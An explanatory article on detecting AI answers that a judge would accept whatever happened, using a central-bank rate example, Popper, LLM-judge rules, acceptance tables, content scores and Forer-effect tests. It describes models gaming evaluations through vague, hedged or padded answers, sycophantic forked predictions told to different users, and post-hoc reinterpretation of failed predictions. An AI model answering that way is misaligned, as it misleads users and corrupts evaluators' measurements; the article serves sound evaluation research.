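# Detecting AI answers that would be judged correct whatever happened

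## What it means for an answer to be right whatever happens

An answer is unfalsifiable if whoever checks it would accept it whatever happened. In the Greek story, King Croesus of Lydia asked the oracle at Delphi whether to attack Persia, and the oracle replied that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own empire. A victory over Persia would have fitted the prophecy just as well, and only a lasting stalemate would have counted against it.

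Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also answer this way. A model that does so may seem well informed and score well on a test even if it has no information about the matter, so evaluators need ways to tell such answers from those that could have been wrong but were right.

Suppose a model is asked whether a central bank will cut, hold or raise its interest rate at its next meeting. The question has three outcomes, meaning mutually exclusive ways it can turn out. An observer who knows the bank's habits and the state of the economy might give a cut a probability of 0.60, a hold 0.35 and a raise 0.05. These are the baseline probabilities, assigned before anyone has heard the model's answer. If the model replies "The bank will cut", it has a 0.40 probability of being wrong.

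The philosopher Karl Popper made this kind of risk his test of whether a theory belongs to empirical science. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he calls a theory falsifiable if it divides all possible observation statements into two non-empty groups, those it permits and those it rules out. The statements it rules out are its "potential falsifiers". For "The bank will cut", these are a hold and a raise. Popper adds that a theory asserts only that its potential falsifiers are false. An unfalsifiable answer has none, so by that standard even a long one asserts nothing about the meeting.

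### The forms such answers take

The most familiar form is the both-sides statement: "Weak hiring argues for a cut, but inflation is still high enough to justify patience." Both halves may be true, and even informative about the economy, but neither commits the model to an outcome. Whether rates are then cut or held, the reader remembers the half that fits.

A vague statement can be right whatever happens without mentioning two sides. "The bank will act to support stability" fits all three outcomes, because the bank would describe any of them that way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) describes vagueness as broad statements that touch many aspects superficially in place of concrete information. In its example, the specific answer is that regular exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer is that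 exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. This answer sounds quite confident and contains no hedge, which is a word or clause such as "probably" or "I am not sure" that openly lowers the speaker's commitment.

An answer can be both hedged and vague. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the old term "weasel words" for vague qualifiers that dodge a firm statement, and give the example "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." It is hard to think of a result that would prove that sentence wrong. The central-bank equivalent would be "Many analysts see some scope for movement."

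An answer can also give numbers without committing to an outcome. If the rate is 4 percent and the bank usually moves it by a quarter of a point, "The rate will end the day between 2 and 6 percent" covers every plausible outcome. A list such as "It could be a cut, a hold or a raise" does the same without numbers.

An answer can also be right whatever happens if it includes an exception that the speaker can fill in later, as in "The bank will cut unless conditions change." Conditions always change somewhat, so a hold need never count against the answer. A conditional is fine if it specifies its exception in advance. For example, "The bank will cut unless Friday's inflation figure is above 3 percent" is wrong if the figure comes in at 2.5 percent and the bank holds. Popper quotes a remark by the eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Black that "a nice adaptation of conditions" will make almost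 any hypothesis fit the facts.

Some evasions can't be detected from a single reply. Suppose a model tells a borrower who hopes for an interest rate cut that the central bank will cut rates, tells a second person who expects a hold that the bank will hold, and tells a third who fears a raise that the bank will raise them. Each answer is falsifiable, and two will turn out false. But one must come true, and the person who received it will have seen only that one. Such a set of answers is a forked prediction. A model can produce one through sycophancy alone, without planning to cover the outcomes. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe sycophancy as agreeing with or validating the user's stated opinions when a neutral reply was due.

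The last form appears only after the announcement. The model answers "The bank will cut", the bank holds, and the model (or someone defending it) explains that the softer tone of the bank's statement amounted to a cut. Popper lists four ways to rescue a theory like this, and all of them work for interest rates. The defender can add a special assumption, such as a shock that stopped a cut the bank had intended. They can change a definition, so that "cut" now includes a hint of future cuts. They can also doubt the report of what happened, or the competence of whoever says the prediction failed. Popper would treat a theory with changed definitions as a new theory and examine it afresh. By that rule, the reinterpreted answer is a second answer, which the model gave after the result was announced.

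### The answer and its judge

In all these cases, whether an answer would be right whatever happens depends on both its wording and the judge, the person or language model that decides whether it was correct. A sufficiently lenient judge can pass any answer, much as a determined defender can save any theory. Popper concedes that the logical form of theories alone can't show whether they are refutable, and that one can ask the question "only with reference to the methods applied" to them.

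For a question about the past, the outcomes are the different answers that could have been the true one. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. A language model judge sees the true answer and marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. One example in the judge's instructions asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, and the reply offers three alternatives: Malia and Sasha, Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia. The instructions class this reply as incorrect because a reply that contradicts the true answer is wrong even if the contradiction is hedged.

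*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), Google's revision of the same test, classes almost the same reply as not attempted. Its rules let a model mention several candidates, but the model must eventually commit to one, and the judge marks that one. The change was meant to remove any benefit from listing possible guesses. The judge in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has more generous instructions. It must accept a reply that "matches, implies or covers" the true answer, and ignore linguistic cues such as hedges. Taken literally, "covers" would make a list of every possibility correct.

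Suppose the bank has cut. Applying the three sets of instructions to the rate question, and reading "covers" literally, gives roughly these verdicts:

| Reply | Wei and colleagues | Haas and colleagues | *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A cut" | correct | correct | correct |
| "Probably a cut, but I am not sure" | correct | correct | correct |
| "A cut, a hold or a raise" | incorrect | not attempted | correct |
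| "Between 2 and 6 percent" | not attempted | not attempted | correct |
| "I don't know" | not attempted | not attempted | not attempted |

The third judge would also pass the list and the range after a hold or a raise, so both are unfalsifiable under that judge. The first two judges give them no credit. The first judge is a little inconsistent, since it treats the list as an error and the range as a non-answer, although the two convey equally little. Its treatment of the range follows from an explicit instruction that a reply such as "more than 50k", where the true figure is 120k, neither confirms nor contradicts that figure.

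Other judges look for a particular kind of hedging. The template in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) is for conversations in which a user pushes a false belief on the model. It fails a final reply that contains a "both-sides hedge that leaves the wrong claim plausibly correct", but allows mild hedging as long as the truth comes across clearly. This works because the false claim is identified from the start, which can't be done before the bank's meeting.

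A judge can also be too strict. The answer "a cut or a hold, but not a raise" could turn out wrong, so it contains a little information, but a judge that accepts only a single candidate gives it no credit.

Judges also shape models during training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people, or a reward model, rate highly. A reward model learns from human choices between answers, then scores new answers during training. In the basic set-up that Bharadwaj and colleagues describe, it takes a question and a response, but not the outcome, and returns a number. A reward model scoring replies about next month's meeting can therefore use only their wording and what it has learned about what people like.

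### Honest uncertainty and saying nothing

An answer can be uncertain without being at fault. If a model answers "70% for a cut", no single meeting can refute it, because the model left 30 percent for the other outcomes. But a scoring rule can mark the 70 percent once the bank has announced its decision. Over many meetings, a model that keeps giving 70 percent when cuts come half the time will score worse than one that gives 50. Wei and colleagues describe a simple check of this kind, which is to collect all the questions on which a model put its confidence at 75 percent and see whether it got 75 percent of them right.

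A full forecast, such as "60 percent cut, 35 percent hold, 5 percent raise", can be tested because it gives each outcome a weight. "It could be a cut, a hold or a raise" also mentions every outcome, but it fits a bank that cuts at nearly every meeting as well as one that hardly ever does. The forecast doesn't fit both, and a long enough run of meetings would show if its weights were wrong. But the judge has to score the numbers to see this. A judge who insists on a verdict of right or wrong, and who excuses the model after a hold because it gave a hold 35 percent, has made an honest forecast unfalsifiable.

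A verbal hedge falls in between. "Probably a cut" still commits the model to a cut, and under both versions of the SimpleQA instructions it is incorrect if the bank holds rates. But "probably" doesn't specify how often such answers should come true. One reader may take it to mean 55 percent and another 85.

"I don't know" is an abstention, not a claim to be right. An unfalsifiable answer such as "The decision will depend on the data" may give the asker no more information about the meeting, but a lenient judge may well mark it correct.

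Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, says that Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. It also condemns "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague or non-committal answers given to avoid controversy or placate people. That definition depends on motive, but an evaluator usually has only the text. It is more practical to ignore motive and ask under which outcomes the judge would accept the answer as correct. By that test, a clumsy but sincere reply can also be unfalsifiable.

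Anthropic also asks for balanced perspectives where they are relevant, which need not conflict with avoiding answers that are right whatever happens. "Should the bank cut?" is partly a question about whose interests matter more, and no announcement will settle it. A two-sided reply to that question doesn't dodge an outcome, but it would if the question were "Will the bank cut?", which an announcement will settle.

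### Why an accuracy score misses the problem

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that the judge marks correct. If the bank cuts rates, a lenient judge will mark both "The bank will cut" and "The bank will cut unless conditions change" correct. If the bank had held rates instead, the same judge would have marked the first answer wrong but could still have marked the second correct. Accuracy does not measure this difference, because the judge compares each answer only with the outcome that occurred.

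Over many meetings with the same baseline, a model that always predicts a cut will be right about 60 percent of the time. One that always answers "a cut or a hold" will be right 95 percent of the time, because it rules out only the unlikely raise. One that always gives an unfalsifiable answer will score 100 percent, and would do so at any other central bank. Among these three models, the less a model's answers exclude, the higher its accuracy. Evaluators can measure how much an answer excludes, called its content, as the baseline probability of the outcomes it rules out. This is 0.40 for "a cut", 0.05 for "a cut or a hold" and zero for an unfalsifiable answer.

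Penalties for wrong answers don't fix this by themselves. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) describes two ways of marking multiple-choice questions. The ordinary one gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by guessing. The other gives 0 for abstaining and subtracts 1/(N−1) points for a wrong answer, where N is the number of choices. With three choices, the penalty is half a point, so a blind guess earns nothing on average: ⅓ × 1 − ⅔ × ½ = 0. Wei and colleagues suggest letting the evaluator choose the penalty. If it is 9 points, a model scores above zero only when more than 90 percent of the answers it attempts are correct.

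On the rate question, "The bank will cut" earns 0.60 points on average under ordinary marking. With the half-point penalty it earns 0.60 − 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.40, and with the 9-point penalty 0.60 − 0.40 × 9 = −3.00. "I don't know" earns 0 under all three schemes. An unfalsifiable answer earns 1 under all three, because the judge never finds it wrong and so never applies the penalty. Raising the penalty discourages rash guesses, as it should, but it also widens the gap in score between committing to an answer and evading the question. *Check The Scoreboard* prevents this evasion by requiring the model to submit a single letter (or, under the second rule, abstain), so it cannot submit a list, but most questions people ask a chatbot are not multiple choice.

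## Judging an answer against every possible outcome

Ordinary marking compares an answer only with the outcome that occurred. The most direct way to find unfalsifiable answers is to have the judge mark each answer against the other outcomes too, as if each had happened.

For the interest-rate question, the evaluator lists the outcomes (a cut, a hold and a raise) and gives the judge the same answer in three separate runs. The judge's instructions state in the first run that the bank cut the rate, in the second that it held, and in the third that it raised. Nothing else changes. The runs are separate so that the judge checks the answer against one outcome at a time instead of comparing the outcomes with one another. The evaluator enters the verdicts in an acceptance table, with a column for each outcome, and flags every answer accepted in every column.

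A fairly lenient judge might produce this table:

| Reply | If the bank cuts | If it holds | If it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bank will cut" | accept | reject | reject |
| "A cut or a hold" | accept | accept | reject |
| "The bank will raise" | reject | reject | accept |
| "The bank will respond to the data" | accept | accept | accept |
| "The bank will cut unless conditions change" | accept | accept | accept |
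| "I don't know" | not attempted | not attempted | not attempted |

The evaluator would flag "The bank will respond to the data" and "The bank will cut unless conditions change". Someone who marks the replies only after a cut sees just the first column of verdicts, where the judge accepts four of the six replies, and can't tell those four apart. The judge gives "I don't know" a separate verdict because it is an abstention.

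No step requires the real outcome, so the evaluator can fill in the table before the bank meets. Each answer needs three judging runs instead of one, and more if the judge's verdicts vary from run to run, as they do for some evasive replies. When Haas and colleagues revised the SimpleQA judge, they had the old one grade each response ten times at a setting that makes a model's output more random, then read the responses on which its grades disagreed most. One question asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The true answer was 7, and the reply was that the show gives no exact number but that he had been there a very long time, which would fit 20 years as well as 7. The grades differed on whether such replies were attempts at all, so the evaluator should record how often the judge accepts a reply of this kind, not a single verdict.

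### The closest published experiment

No published evaluation appears to run this whole procedure on AI answers. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work, but it tests the judges. It replaced the true reference answer shown to a judge with a false one and had the judge grade again. For a question whose true answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the replacement might be fellow goalkeeper Jens Lehmann or a random person who had never played football. Each question came with two candidate answers, one matching each reference. Grading both candidates against both references gives a two-by-two table of acceptances, in which a good judge accepts only the matching pairs.

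Many judges failed to follow a reference answer that was false. On science questions whose reference answers had been randomly replaced, the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 96.0 to 36.2 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent. A judge that rejected everything would have scored 50 percent. In the worst errors, judges rejected candidates that matched the stated reference, apparently because the reference conflicted with what the judges had learned in training. The drop in accuracy almost vanished when Lee and colleagues chose replacements that the judge already treated as true. More detailed instructions, worked examples and prompts to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

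The paper describes substantial drops for all its judges, but its figures show smaller drops for models trained to reason. Qwen-3-30B with reasoning switched on fell only from 99.0 to 85.2 on the same science questions, while the ordinary version fell from 98.6 to 49.3. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets in the main comparison. A capable current judge can probably follow a stated outcome even when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

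These failures should matter less for forecasts than for trivia, because a judge that has never learned what the bank decided has no remembered answer to conflict with the outcome in its instructions. An evaluator can also test the judge beforehand with the plain answers "a cut", "a hold" and "a raise". The judge should accept each answer only when it matches the outcome in the instructions. However, all the candidate answers in the experiment were specific, so it didn't test how often judges accept a vague answer under a false reference.

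### How much an answer rules out

The flag only separates answers that rule out nothing from all the others, so it treats "a cut or a hold" the same as "a cut", although the first is much less likely to be wrong. Content, the baseline probability of the outcomes an answer rules out, is a finer measure. It is based on Popper's view that a theory has more empirical content when more possible observations would falsify it.

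In the early 1950s the philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap turned a similar idea into a number. They defined the content of a statement as 1 minus its probability. Their probabilities were logical ones, spread over all the complete descriptions of a small artificial world. For a forecasting question, an evaluator can use the baseline probabilities instead:

content = 1 − baseline probability of the outcomes under which the judge accepts the answer

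With the same baseline (0.60 for a cut, 0.35 for a hold and 0.05 for a raise), "the bank will cut" again has a content of 0.40, "a cut or a hold" has 0.05, and "the bank will respond to the data" has zero.

Bar-Hillel and Carnap also proposed a logarithmic version, which measures information in bits as −log₂ of the probability. It gives about 0.74 bits for the cut, 0.07 for the cut or hold, and again zero for the answer that fits everything.

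Neither version depends on whether the answer is true, so content alone would be a bad way to mark answers. "The bank will raise" has a content of 0.95, more than twice that of "the bank will cut", because a raise is so unlikely. Adding detail also increases content. If the baseline gives a half-point cut a probability of 0.10, then predicting one has a content of 0.90. A model rewarded only for content would learn to make improbable, detailed claims. At the extreme, a self-contradiction such as "the bank will both cut and raise" has a content of 1, since no outcome fits it. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this result because they held that a contradiction asserts too much to be true. Popper wanted bold theories because they can be severely tested, but he also required them to pass those tests.

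### Rewarding content only when the answer is right

One way to combine the two is to give an answer a point if the judge accepts it, then subtract the chance it had of being accepted anyway:

score = (1 if accepted, otherwise 0) − baseline probability of the accepted outcomes

This is an illustration, not a published metric. Applied to the interest-rate question, it gives:

| Reply | If the bank cuts | If it holds | If it raises | Average at the baseline |
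|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bank will cut" | +0.40 | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| "A cut or a hold" | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.95 | 0 |
| "The bank will raise" | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.95 | 0 |
| "The bank will respond to the data" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A correct answer scores exactly its content. An unfalsifiable answer always scores zero, the same as an abstention, because it gets a point for being correct and then loses all of it. The wild claim no longer gains anything on average either. It gets a large reward if there is a raise, but the small penalties it gets the other 19 times in 20 cancel that out.

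More generally, if the accepted outcomes have a baseline probability *p* and occur with frequency *q* when the model gives that answer, the average score is *q* − *p*. The score is positive only if those outcomes occur more often when the model gives the answer than the baseline predicts. Suppose that over 100 meetings a model predicts a cut 60 times and is right 48 times, and predicts a hold 40 times and is right 26 times. Its predicted cuts come true 80 percent of the time against a baseline of 60 percent, and its predicted holds 65 percent of the time against 35 percent. Its total score is 60 × 0.20 + 40 × 0.30 = 24 points, or 0.24 per meeting. A model that always answers "a cut or a hold" has a higher accuracy, 95 percent compared with 74 percent, but its average score is zero.

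A flaw in this score is that it can favor an answer the model thinks is less likely. Suppose the model gives a cut a probability of 0.55, a hold 0.42 and a raise 0.03. Answering "a cut" would score 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05 on average, and "a hold" would score 0.42 − 0.35 = +0.07. The model does best by answering "a hold", which would mislead the person who asked. Brier and log scores avoid this because they grade stated probabilities, so the model can report all three.

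### Grading answers by how specific they are

Researchers who study whether models get facts right have a closely related problem, because a model can raise its accuracy by being less specific. A model can easily get a person's exact date of birth wrong, but it is less likely to get the year wrong and very unlikely to get the century wrong.

In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) graded answers for both accuracy and informativeness. In their setting, GRANOLA QA, each question has an ordered list of correct answers. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list runs from Westcliff-on-Sea to Essex to England. GRANOLA accuracy counts a match with any entry as correct. Informativeness equals e^(−λ(*i*−1)), where *i* is the position of the matching entry and the evaluator chooses λ. If λ is 0.5, the town scores 1, the county 0.61 and the country 0.37,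 while a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0.

Yona and colleagues checked the quality of these lists and treated an answer as trivial if someone could produce it from the question with the name removed. "Earth" is trivial for any question about where a person was born. The automatic procedure that wrote the lists let some trivial answers through. In a hand check of 124 questions, about 6 percent had a trivial answer in their lists. For example, the list for a question about which music label represents the singer Sarah Buxton included "a music label". A model that gave that reply would count as accurate whichever label represented her.

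To make models choose a suitable level of detail, the same researchers sampled several answers to a question and had a model state what they had in common. If the samples give three different dates in 1958, the final answer is "1958". For PaLM 2-M, a Google model, this cut wrong answers from 50 percent to roughly 36 percent and raised the share of correct but coarse answers from about 5 to 20 percent. Telling the model to say when it didn't know reduced errors by a similar amount, but it then declined about 20 percent of the questions, compared with 7 percent under the sampling method. So some coarse answers reflect knowledge, and a judge that accepts only exact dates will miss that knowledge.

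*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) later built specificity into training. It gave a correct answer at level *j* of such a list a reward of 1/√*j*, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If the model is sure of the third-level answer, giving it earns 0.58, so naming the most specific answer earns more on average only if the model has at least a 79 percent chance of getting it right. (The average reward is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is that chance.) After the full training, which also included a stage that taught the model when to abstain, the GRANOLA accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.1 to 74.8 percent and its informativeness from 53.4 to 64.2. An abstention scores zero on informativeness, so declining more questions can't by itself explain the second gain.

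Under the reward that Cohen and colleagues used, even a trivial answer on the list, such as "a music label", would score higher than an abstention. The GRANOLA weights have the same weakness, because both depend on an answer's place in the list and not on how likely it was to be right anyway. Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure would give "a music label" a score of zero.

### Making a claim vaguer until it is safe

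A system can also start from a specific answer and weaken it. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, NeurIPS 2025) treats a claim as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A vaguer claim covers a larger set, so it is less likely to be false. This is the same idea as an acceptance table, with possible worlds in place of outcomes.

The procedure draws 100 answers to a question from a small model, Llama 3 8B, and groups those that mean the same. It starts with the most common group, then adds the groups closest to it in meaning, so each set contains the one before. A larger model writes a general claim for each set. If the set contains New York and Los Angeles but leaves out Chicago, the claim might be that the largest American city is on the coast. The procedure then uses questions with known answers to find how large the sets must be to reach a chosen rate of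 factual claims.

On SimpleQA, the small model overtook GPT-4o in factuality by answering less specifically. Jiang and colleagues also measured how much information the claims still conveyed, using the negative log probability that a language model assigned to each claim given the question. This quantity, which is closely related to the measure in bits, fell steadily as factuality rose.

The rate of factual claims can match its target on average even when individual claims are empty. The paper reports that the rate followed the chosen target closely and takes this as a sign that the system avoids trivially true answers, but some of its own examples suggest otherwise. A model trained to do the rewriting started from the claim that the cricketer Carl Rackemann played 10 one-day internationals. Asked for a version it was "somewhat confident" about, it gave a number from 0 to 143. Asked for a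 confident version, it gave "a positive integer", which would be true of anyone who had played at all.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, deleted doubtful statements instead of weakening them. A user of their system asks for a biography and specifies what share of its statements should be correct. To make training examples, they had a model write a biography, split it into single facts, and removed the facts the model was least confident in until the rest met the target. Before training, 15.9 percent of the model's biographies had at least 80 percent correct facts, and none were entirely correct. After training, 18.7 percent met a stated target of 80 percent, and 23.6 percent met a stated target of 100 percent. The model met the strictest target most often, probably because it writes only a few safe facts when the target is 100 percent, and a single true sentence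 is enough to meet it. Counting the facts in each output, as Gong and colleagues also do, reveals very short answers, but an uninformative statement such as "she was born somewhere" could still count as a fact.

### Empty outputs that count as factual

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that split a model's output into claims, score how well reference documents support each one, and delete those that score below a threshold. The filter sets the threshold on separate data so that, with a chosen probability, every claim it keeps is correct. The usual measure of success, empirical factuality, is the share of outputs that contain no false claims. By convention, an output counts as factual even if the filter has deleted every claim and left it empty.

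Chen and colleagues propose several additional metrics. The non-empty rate is the share of outputs that keep at least one claim. Non-vacuous empirical factuality is the share of those non-empty outputs in which every claim is correct. Suppose a filter empties 60 of 100 outputs, and 30 of the other 40 contain only correct claims. Empirical factuality, which counts empty outputs as correct, is then 0.90, the non-empty rate is 0.40 and non-vacuous factuality is 0.75. They found that at high factuality targets, the filters often produced outputs of little or no use. When they replaced a quarter of the claims in both the calibration and test data with plausible falsehoods, the filter could still reach its factuality target, but the non-empty rate fell sharply.

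The other main metric is sufficient correctness, which measures whether an output contains enough correct information to work out the answer to the question. A conditional version covers only cases where the unfiltered output already had enough, to show whether the filter removed something the reader needed. Sufficient correctness is the most useful of the four metrics for detecting unfalsifiable answers. "The bank will respond to the data" passes the first two metrics because it is non-empty and true, but it fails this one because a reader can't tell from it whether the bank cut rates.

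*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the treatment of empty outputs can matter. It compares five ways of training models to be more factual and measures precision, the share of a response's claims that web evidence supports. One method, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies, at 0.374 against 0.351 for the untrained model. But its responses contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the untrained model. On a set of general factual requests, FAITH's precision was 0.101 when responses without claims counted as zero and 0.781 when they were left out. Non-vacuous factuality also leaves out empty responses, so it can be misleading unless the non-empty rate is reported with it.

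Long answers have the opposite problem, as they can include supported claims that don't address the request. For each method that gave long answers, Amatya and colleagues found such claims in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the general requests. The real effect is probably smaller, because people who checked a sample agreed with only 55 percent of the removals. A forecast can also be padded with true sentences about what central banks do. An evaluator should therefore ask the judge only about the part of the answer that addresses the question, because the judge may otherwise accept the answer for its padding.

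All of these metrics still score a claim against what actually happened. They can show that an answer is coarse, short or irrelevant, but only the full acceptance table directly tests whether the judge would have accepted it if the outcome had been different.

### Incomplete lists of outcomes

The table needs a column for every possible outcome. If the evaluator lists only a rate cut and a hold, the judge will accept the answer "a cut or a hold" in both columns, and the evaluator will flag it even though a raise would have refuted it. The bank might also postpone the meeting, so the table needs a column for anything else that could happen.

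Conditional answers require even more outcomes. "The bank will cut unless Friday's inflation figure is above 3 percent" is a fair prediction, but a judge told only that the bank held may excuse it, since inflation might have been high. The evaluator has to pair each of the three possible decisions with both a high and a low inflation figure, which makes six outcomes. The judge can then reject the answer if the bank held when inflation was low.

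An evaluator cannot list every possible outcome for an open question, such as who will win a prize, but can sample them, perhaps by generating plausible alternatives as Lee and colleagues did. One justified rejection shows that an answer is falsifiable, but acceptance across the whole sample is weaker evidence that it is unfalsifiable. If the evaluator draws outcomes at random according to their baseline probabilities, an answer with a content of 0.10 has a 0.90 chance of being accepted on each draw. It would pass 30 draws about 4 percent of the time (0.90³⁰ ≈ 0.04). An answer that passes all 30 therefore probably rules out less than a tenth of what might happen, which is negligible for most purposes.

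### Judges that credit any list with the right answer in it

Instructions for short-answer tests differ on how to grade replies that name several candidates without choosing one. Wei and colleagues class them as incorrect, and Haas and colleagues as not attempted. The judge for *SealQA* (2025), a test for models that search the web, may accept hedging and guesses if the reply includes the full answer and nothing incorrect, but it must not credit a reply that contradicts itself. *Cortex* (2026), which uses SimpleQA questions, has a judge that marks a reply "not attempted" if it is too vague to make a factual claim. This rule is sensible, but the judge still has to decide what "too vague" means, and an acceptance table would give it a way to test for that.

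The judge that Jiang and colleagues used has the most permissive instructions. If a reply names several possibilities, the judge may mark it inconsistent only if none of them is right. It must accept "Something" when the answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" when the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. Jiang and colleagues wanted a measure that did not penalize generality, and they tracked informativeness separately. As a measure of knowledge, however, it would be useless, because it would accept "Somebody wrote it" for any book. The judge in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* is nearly as permissive, since it must accept any reply that "covers" the true answer.

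With a judge like this, the table correctly flags "a cut, a hold or a raise". But a lenient judge may also accept "the bank will cut" after a hold, on the ground that the bank's statement sounded softer. The evaluator would then fault the answer when the problem is the judge. Testing the judge on plain answers first reveals this leniency, and writing resolution criteria before the result is known leaves less room for it.

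A strict judge creates a different problem, because it can reject an answer that rules nothing out. Under the original SimpleQA instructions, the judge would reject "a cut, a hold or a raise" whatever the outcome. Computing content from those verdicts would give 1, the same as for a contradiction. A reply that the judge always rejects therefore needs checking before anyone calls it bold. The score that subtracts the baseline avoids this error, because it gives the reply 0 − 0 = 0.

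How much these rules affect a model's results depends on how often it avoids committing to an answer. On the revised SimpleQA test, Haas and colleagues recorded 1.1 percent of replies from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as not attempted, compared with 64.5 percent from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. When the two models did commit, they were about equally accurate, at 55.9 and 54.1 percent. The unattempted replies include plain refusals, so these figures don't show how many a more generous judge would have credited. Grades can also depend heavily on which judge is used. When Amatya and colleagues had a second language model regrade the same answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, up to a third of the grades changed.

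### Whose baseline?

Content and the score also depend on who sets the probabilities. Suppose the bank's governor has strongly hinted at a cut, and informed observers now put the probability of one at 0.90. Against that baseline, "the bank will cut" has a content of 0.10. If the evaluator keeps using the old figure of 0.60, a model that only repeats the news will average 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 points per meeting and appear to be good at forecasting. The baseline should therefore reflect whatever was public when the model answered.

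Yona and colleagues mention a similar problem with facts about the past. A model asked where someone was born can guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name. The guess looks informative compared with a baseline that ignores the name, but much less so compared with one that uses it. Reasonable evaluators could choose either baseline, depending on whether they want to credit inference from names or only knowledge of the person.

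The flag for unfalsifiable answers does not depend on the probabilities assigned to individual outcomes. If the list of outcomes is complete and the judge accepts an answer under all of them, their probabilities add up to 1, so the answer's content is zero.

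## Checking whether an answer fits its own case better than others

An acceptance table needs a list of outcomes, which many answers don't have. If a chatbot tells a woman that she seems disciplined but feels insecure inside, no later announcement will show whether it was right. The same is true of some diagnoses, a model's explanation of a decision, and its account of its own character. For such answers, the evaluator can test whether the same answer fits a different subject equally well. If the chatbot's description fits a stranger as well as it fits the woman, it contains nothing specific to her.

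To run the test on personality readings, the evaluator collects one reading for each of, say, 20 people and removes names and other identifying details. Each person then rates several readings, including their own, without knowing which is theirs. The result is a simple difference:

self-advantage = average fit to an answer's own case − average fit to other cases

If people give their own readings an average of 4.3 out of 5 and strangers' readings 4.2, the readings are almost interchangeable despite the high marks. Averages of 3.5 and 1.5 would show that the readings contain much more about each individual. Several people should rate each reading, so that flattering wording raises both averages and doesn't affect the gap between them. A generous rater doesn't affect the gap either, because they mark every reading up.

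The evaluator can also ask people to pick their own reading from a line-up. If each line-up has four readings, 20 people guessing at random would average 5 correct picks and would get 10 or more only about 1.4 percent of the time.

Removing names may not be enough, because a model can repeat what the user told it. A nurse who mentioned her job will recognize a reading about long shifts as her own, even if the model worked out nothing else about her. Comparing her reading with those of other nurses avoids this problem.

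### Forer's classroom experiment

A classroom experiment shows why the comparison is necessary. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) describes giving a personality test to the 39 students in his introductory psychology class. A week later, each student received a typed sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, taken largely from a newsstand astrology book. One was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Because there was a quiz that day, Forer could seat the students two seats apart without arousing suspicion, which kept them from seeing each other's copies.

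The students rated how well the sketch revealed their personality, from 0 to 5. Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for an average of 4.26. All but one also rated the test itself 4 or 5.

They also marked each statement true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 of the 13 on average. Acceptance varied between statements. Thirty-eight students agreed that they were self-critical, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. One student accepted just five statements and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the test 4. Forer concluded that overall ratings are more misleading than marks for individual statements, which is a good reason to collect both.

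The sketch's self-advantage is zero because every student received the same sketch. One class that trusted its teacher can't show how common such credulity is, but it shows that people can rate a description highly when it contains no information specific to them. Psychologists call this the Forer effect, or the Barnum effect. Forer pointed to matching procedures as a better test. He reported that they had supported trained clinicians' conclusions from projective tests (such as inkblots), but not the claims of people using non-standardized handwriting analysis.

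### Readings from chatbots

People also accept AI readings that have nothing to do with them. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, had 238 people fill in astrology and personality questionnaires and play a simulated investment game. They then received fictitious predictions about their future investing, attributed to an AI, astrology and personality psychology. Half the participants got favorable predictions and half got unfavorable ones. The favorable predictions were rated significantly higher for validity, reliability, usefulness and personalization, so a rating of how personal an answer feels partly measures how pleasant it is.

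Two studies of fortune-telling with chatbots in China found similar enthusiasm. In *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 23,340 comments from the social media platform Xiaohongshu and interviewed 32 users and professional diviners. Most commenters who took a clear position thought the readings were accurate, often because a reading fitted their life story or something that had already happened. In *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) classed 61 percent of 1,045 posts as positive and 6 percent as negative. The positive posts included jokes about AI replacing fortune-tellers. People who post about a reading may also be more impressed than those who don't.

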